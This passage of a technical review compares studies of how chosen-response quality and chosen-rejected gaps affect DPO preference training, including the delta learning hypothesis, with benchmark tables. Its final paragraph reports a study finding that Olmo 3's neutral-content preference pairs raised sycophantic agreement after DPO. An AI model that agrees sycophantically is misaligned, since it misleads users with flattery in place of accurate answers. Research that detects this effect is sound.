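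where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are again the changes in log-probability since training began. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

$$\beta(d_A - d_B) = \log\frac{\pi_w(A)}{\pi_l(A)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(B)}{\pi_l(B)}$$

This holds for every A and B at once if the log-probability of each response changes by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. The ideal trained model is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

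DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the difference.

Assuming independence is reasonable when the order depends only on which model wrote each response, because the two models answer separately. The assumption fails when a labeller compares two responses and marks the better one. Suppose a model writes A and B equally often, and a perfect labeller always prefers A. Among random pairs, A makes up 75% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones, so the formula with $\beta = 1$ implies a 90% preference for A. But the labeller chooses A in every pair that contains both responses, so the DPO loss would push the preference towards 100%.

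Pan and colleagues note that if $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Changing the rejected responses may matter little if the change affects only texts that rarely appear among the chosen ones.

### Varying each response separately

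Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI, as supervised fine-tuning had left it. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them from best to worst by the scores of a Skywork reward model. They then changed one side of the pair at a time, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 12.7%, and each result below is an average of three runs:

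| Chosen (average score) | Rejected (average score) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 36.5% |
| Best (−0.9) | Low (−4.9) | 34.5% |
| Best (−0.9) | Medium (−4.2) | 34.2% |
| Best (−0.9) | High (−3.2) | 33.6% |
| High (−3.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 30.9% |
| Medium (−4.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 26.7% |
| Low (−4.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised it by 2.9 points, although the rejected response's score changed by more than the chosen response's did. The paper describes the effect of the rejected response as inconsistent, which is true of its benchmarks taken together, but on this one the win rate rose each time the rejected response got worse.

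Improving only the chosen response also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues built six more datasets to separate the two effects:

| Dataset | Chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Worse chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Better chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
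| Same chosen, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Worse chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

When the gap between chosen and rejected responses was similar, better chosen responses added 8.7 points for wide gaps and 7.1 for narrow ones. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from wider gaps, but the wide-gap datasets in that comparison also had better chosen responses.

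A further experiment kept the best chosen responses fixed and had the current model write new rejected responses throughout training. In theory, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. At the start of training, every pair has about the same weight, and lowering the probability of a model's own random samples has no effect on average, because more likely samples also come up more often. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and fine-tuning scored 35.8%. Their scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

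Rejected responses from a fixed dataset did help somewhat, however. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and 77.4 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Fine-tuning on the same chosen responses scored 57.1 and 74.1.

### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from a pair even if both responses are below its own standard, as long as the chosen one is better in some informative way. Their simplest test is the experiment with bold section headings, in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 16,000 examples. Here the number of headings plays the part of quality:

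| Training | Average headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past both. The last two rows show that DPO doesn't simply add headings regardless of the data.

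For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues removed all responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback. The best remaining model was Vicuna 33B, which Chatbot Arena users ranked below even the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuning lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5.

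The main experiment used the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 model as Pan and colleagues. The official Tülu 3 preference data contains responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge, at a cost of about $10,000 for the judging alone. Geng and colleagues replaced it with pairs in which a small model's response is preferred to that of an even smaller model from the same family. The averages over 11 benchmarks were:

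| Preference data | Average score of the chosen responses' writer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Official Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the official data is too small to mean much, especially since both teams picked the best of several random seeds. But matching the official data with such small models is a strong result. The same pairing also matched the official preference data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with a score of 55.0 against 54.8.

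Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, beats the starting model on 7 of the 11 benchmarks, including competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2). Some of the improvement could therefore come from imitating a model that is better at mathematics. IFEval gives clearer evidence that a model can improve by training on a weaker model's responses. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0 on it, yet training on Qwen's responses raised the starting model's score from 71.3 to 78.6.

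*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the idea to models that write out long chains of reasoning. It compares two sets of preference pairs. In the first, the chosen response comes from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model. The second pairs correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. DPO on either set improved reasoning by a similar amount.

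### How good and how far apart the responses must be

Geng and colleagues then built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model performed better when the average gap between the two responses' ratings was wider, up to about 0.55 points. Beyond that, wider gaps made no difference. The official Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

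The quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly when it was low. Pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model improved the trained model less than their gap would predict, probably because the 1.5B model is much weaker than the starting model. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as the starting model, using a better one added little. This comparison used the best dataset for each writer, which favours larger models because they have more possible partners (six for the 72B model and one for the 1.5B model). The gains levelled off despite this advantage, which makes the finding more convincing.

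High-quality chosen responses are not enough by themselves. Two datasets left the model worse than before training, even though their chosen responses came from the 72B model, whose responses were the best of all. Their rejected responses came from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO is then suppressing good behaviour.

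They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a classifier is a list of numbers $\theta$ that assigns each input to one of two classes. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker one, $\theta_r$. With a simplified preference loss, the average update points in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

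where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of $\theta$. Each teacher may be less accurate than the student, but their difference still points partly towards the correct classifier, because the better teacher is closer to it. The rest of the difference is error, which does harm only if it reinforces the student's own mistakes. With thousands of dimensions and teachers whose errors point in random directions, this rarely happens. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Two real language models are unlikely to differ in random directions, because each has consistent habits of style.

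### Why a model can surpass its chosen responses

The ratio formula appears to support a limit set by the chosen responses, but only in the special case that Pan and colleagues single out. Suppose that the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the chosen responses are right 50% of the time, and the rejected ones 40%. The odds of a right answer after ideal training are

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \left(\frac{0.5/0.4}{0.5/0.6}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

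The trained model is right 69% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Both figures are higher than the accuracy of the chosen responses.

The same happens if quality varies continuously. Suppose that responses differ only in quality, and that quality is normally distributed with the same spread in all three sources. Let the averages be $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, $\mu_w$ for the chosen responses and $\mu_l$ for the rejected ones. The formula then gives a trained model with an average quality of

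$$\mu_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\beta}$$

The expression depends only on the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change it. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, it reduces to $\mu_w$, the earlier special case.

Real training falls far short of this ideal because it stops early and has to estimate the ratio from a limited number of pairs. If the chosen responses are poor, very few pairs contain a response as good as those the model should learn to write, so the model has to extrapolate. This is probably why the quality of the chosen responses matters more in practice than in the formula.

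However, a model can extrapolate far beyond the responses it was trained on. In the heading experiment, the training responses had two or three headings, yet the model learned to write 81. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data, but their proof assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, all responses depend on the same parameters, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others.

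### How far the two accounts conflict

Both studies trained the same starting model, so their results are easier to compare than usual. Pan and colleagues reached 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2 using the best of five responses as the chosen one. Geng and colleagues reached 36.1% using chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model that itself scores 17.8%. The second study used more prompts and different evaluation settings, so the near tie is partly a coincidence, but it shows that a high win rate doesn't require excellent chosen responses.

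The studies used different benchmarks, but this explains little of their disagreement. AlpacaEval 2 is the main test for Pan and colleagues but only one of 11 for Geng and colleagues. On MMLU (a test of general knowledge), IFEval and GSM8K, better chosen responses in the six-dataset experiment added an average of 2.0 to 2.3 points, while wider gaps added 0.2 to 0.3. These effects are smaller than on AlpacaEval 2, but the quality of the chosen response still has a larger effect than the gap.

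The range of quality probably explains more. The six datasets draw on the original UltraFeedback responses, many of which came from early chat models such as Alpaca 7B, so the worse chosen responses were probably below the starting model's own standard. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that range. The study's tables don't include reward scores for the starting model's own responses, so we can't check this directly. The gaps were also fairly wide, with averages from 1.3 to 4.5 on the reward model's scale. If they were all past the point where wider gaps stop helping, changing them would have little effect.

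Pan and colleagues also define "quality" differently, by the scores of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the reward model that ranked only 42% of RM-Bench pairs correctly when the wrong response had the better style. They defend this choice by noting that models trained on its selections did better than models trained on a judge's selections. Still, some of what they call quality is probably style that the AlpacaEval judge also favors.

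Geng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 5 or 10, but their loss divides each response's change in log-probability by its length in tokens. Their chosen responses averaged about 700 tokens, so these values correspond to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.007 to 0.014 in the ordinary loss, well below the 0.1 that Pan and colleagues used. In the formula, a smaller $\beta$ gives the gap more influence, so Geng and colleagues' setting favours delta learning.

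The results are consistent if chosen responses should be at least about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. However, in the first experiment by Pan and colleagues, moving from high-quality to the best chosen responses still added 5.6 points, without the levelling off that Geng and colleagues found.

### Moderate gaps between good responses

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties on the same Tülu 3 model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and each test used about 30,000 pairs. When the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses were matched, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 led to an average score 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. This agrees with Pan and colleagues.

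A gap of 2 or 3 between the chosen and rejected responses gave the best results. A gap of 1 gave results 1.3 points lower on average, perhaps because more of those pairs were in the wrong order. A gap of 4 or more gave results 5.4 points lower. Geng and colleagues found no such decline, but on this scale the rejected response in a pair with a gap of 4 often has an obvious fault, so the pair may be too easy to teach the model much.

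He and colleagues then added their improvements one at a time, always with 14,000 pairs. The averages are over five benchmarks:

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.0 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 40.4 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 42.2 |
| Moderate gaps | 42.6 |
| Higher-scoring chosen responses | 44.0 |
| One response from the model itself, one from another model | 44.6 |
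| Prompts on which different models score similarly | 45.7 |

The quality of the chosen response added 1.4 points and a moderate gap between the chosen and rejected responses added 0.5, though the order in which they were added may affect these figures. The largest gain after the first round of DPO came from the labeller. Separate scores from the Llama judge also produced better models than scores from the Skywork reward model that Pan and colleagues used, even though Skywork scored much higher on RewardBench (94.3 against 84.0).

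### Mixing on-policy and other responses

He and colleagues compared pairs made only of the starting model's own responses, pairs made only of other models' responses, and pairs with one of each. Mixed pairs beat the others by 2.6 and 1.4 points, but only when either source could supply the chosen response. Fixing the roles was much worse, as averages over three benchmarks show:

| Pairs | Average score |
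|---|---|
| No preference training | 16.9 |
| Mixed, either source can be chosen | 29.4 |
| Own response always chosen | 23.4 |
| Other model's response always chosen | 15.9 |

With fixed roles, the model can lower the loss by recognizing who wrote a response and ignoring its quality. In the last result, training brought no improvement, as two of the three scores stayed close to their starting values and the third fell by 5 points. He and colleagues call this a catastrophic collapse, which overstates the decline.

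This seems to contradict the experiment in which Pan and colleagues also preferred other models' responses to the model's own and got good results. The difference may be that their rejected responses came from the current model throughout training, so the responses that DPO pushed down changed as the model did. With a fixed set, DPO keeps pushing the model away from its old responses even after the model has stopped writing them, which may not improve it.

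Pan and colleagues also tried replacing only some pairs. For 10% or 20% of prompts, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and compared the best of them with the existing chosen response. The higher-scoring of the two became the chosen response and the other became the rejected one. With high-quality chosen responses in the rest of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with 10% on-policy pairs and to 39.2% with 20%. GSM8K accuracy also rose by more than a point, while the TruthfulQA score fell by about two.

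The paper reports a smaller gain, from 25.8% to 27.7%, when the chosen responses are of lower quality. This gain is probably overstated, because the 25.8% matches the score of a run whose chosen responses were worse than those in the mixed dataset. The run with the same chosen responses as the mixed dataset scored 26.7%, so the gain over that run is only 1 point. On-policy responses therefore seem to help more when the chosen responses are already good.

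### The risk of using only two models

Pairs also have fixed roles when the chosen response always comes from one model and the rejected response from another. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such pairs often work badly. They took a preference dataset of responses from many models, judged by a model, and replaced every pair with a chosen response from Qwen3 4B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. They then trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. With the replacement pairs, three got worse, and the others stayed level or improved much less.

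Other pairs of models, from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, did little better. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the original data but lost 0.1 points from the two-model data, averaged over the different pairs.

Curci and colleagues trace the problem to style. Suppose that a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and a share $p_r$ of the smaller model's do. Someone who sees only whether each response has the feature, and guesses when both or neither do, can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

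$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}$$

If the shares are 80% and 50%, this is 65%. More data doesn't help, because every pair comes from the same two models. The difference can also be larger within one kind of prompt, such as mathematics, than across the whole dataset.

DPO can magnify such a habit. The odds of a list are four times as high among chosen responses as among rejected ones, so by the ratio formula, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of writing a list by $4^{1/\beta}$, or about a million when $\beta$ is 0.1. A model can therefore exaggerate the quirks of its chosen responses, as the heading experiment showed, through the same mechanism that lets it surpass their quality.

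Using more models weakens the link between lists and chosen responses, because a model that often writes lists will sometimes write the rejected response. Curci and colleagues found that adding models recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models they trained, even though they still ordered pairs by model size and used no judge. Some link remains if better models generally write more lists.

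These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data using a single pair of models. The two studies used different writers, and Geng and colleagues trained larger models on average and tuned their best setup over several dataset sizes and random seeds. The success of delta learning may depend on a favourable choice of writers. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's responses to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered the Qwen3 model's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. In that study's other size-ordered datasets, the larger model was more accurate on average, but only about a fifth of pairs had one right and one wrong answer. The rest were gold ties, in which style has more influence.

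### Use in released models

Olmo 3 is the clearest case of a released model family that uses size-ordered pairs. Its developers adopted the ordering rule and a wide gap, but their chosen responses were not weak, because Qwen3 32B wrote them. DPO on the pairs still helped where fine-tuning on the chosen responses did harm, as the hypothesis predicts.

The developers also used pairs that a model judge had ordered. *Olmo 3* reports that using better models to write the responses gave no gain by itself. Judged pairs helped once the developers ensured a clear difference in quality between the two responses, and combining them with pairs ordered by model size worked best. This would be expected if adding a second source of pairs dilutes the patterns peculiar to a single pair of models.

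LLM-jp-4, Ministral 3 and Mellum2 did not adopt size-ordered pairs.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* links Olmo 3's preference pairs to an unintended rise in sycophantic agreement after DPO, even though the pairs' content is neutral. Checking the order of each pair would not reveal this, because the trait lies in how the two models' responses differ across the whole dataset.
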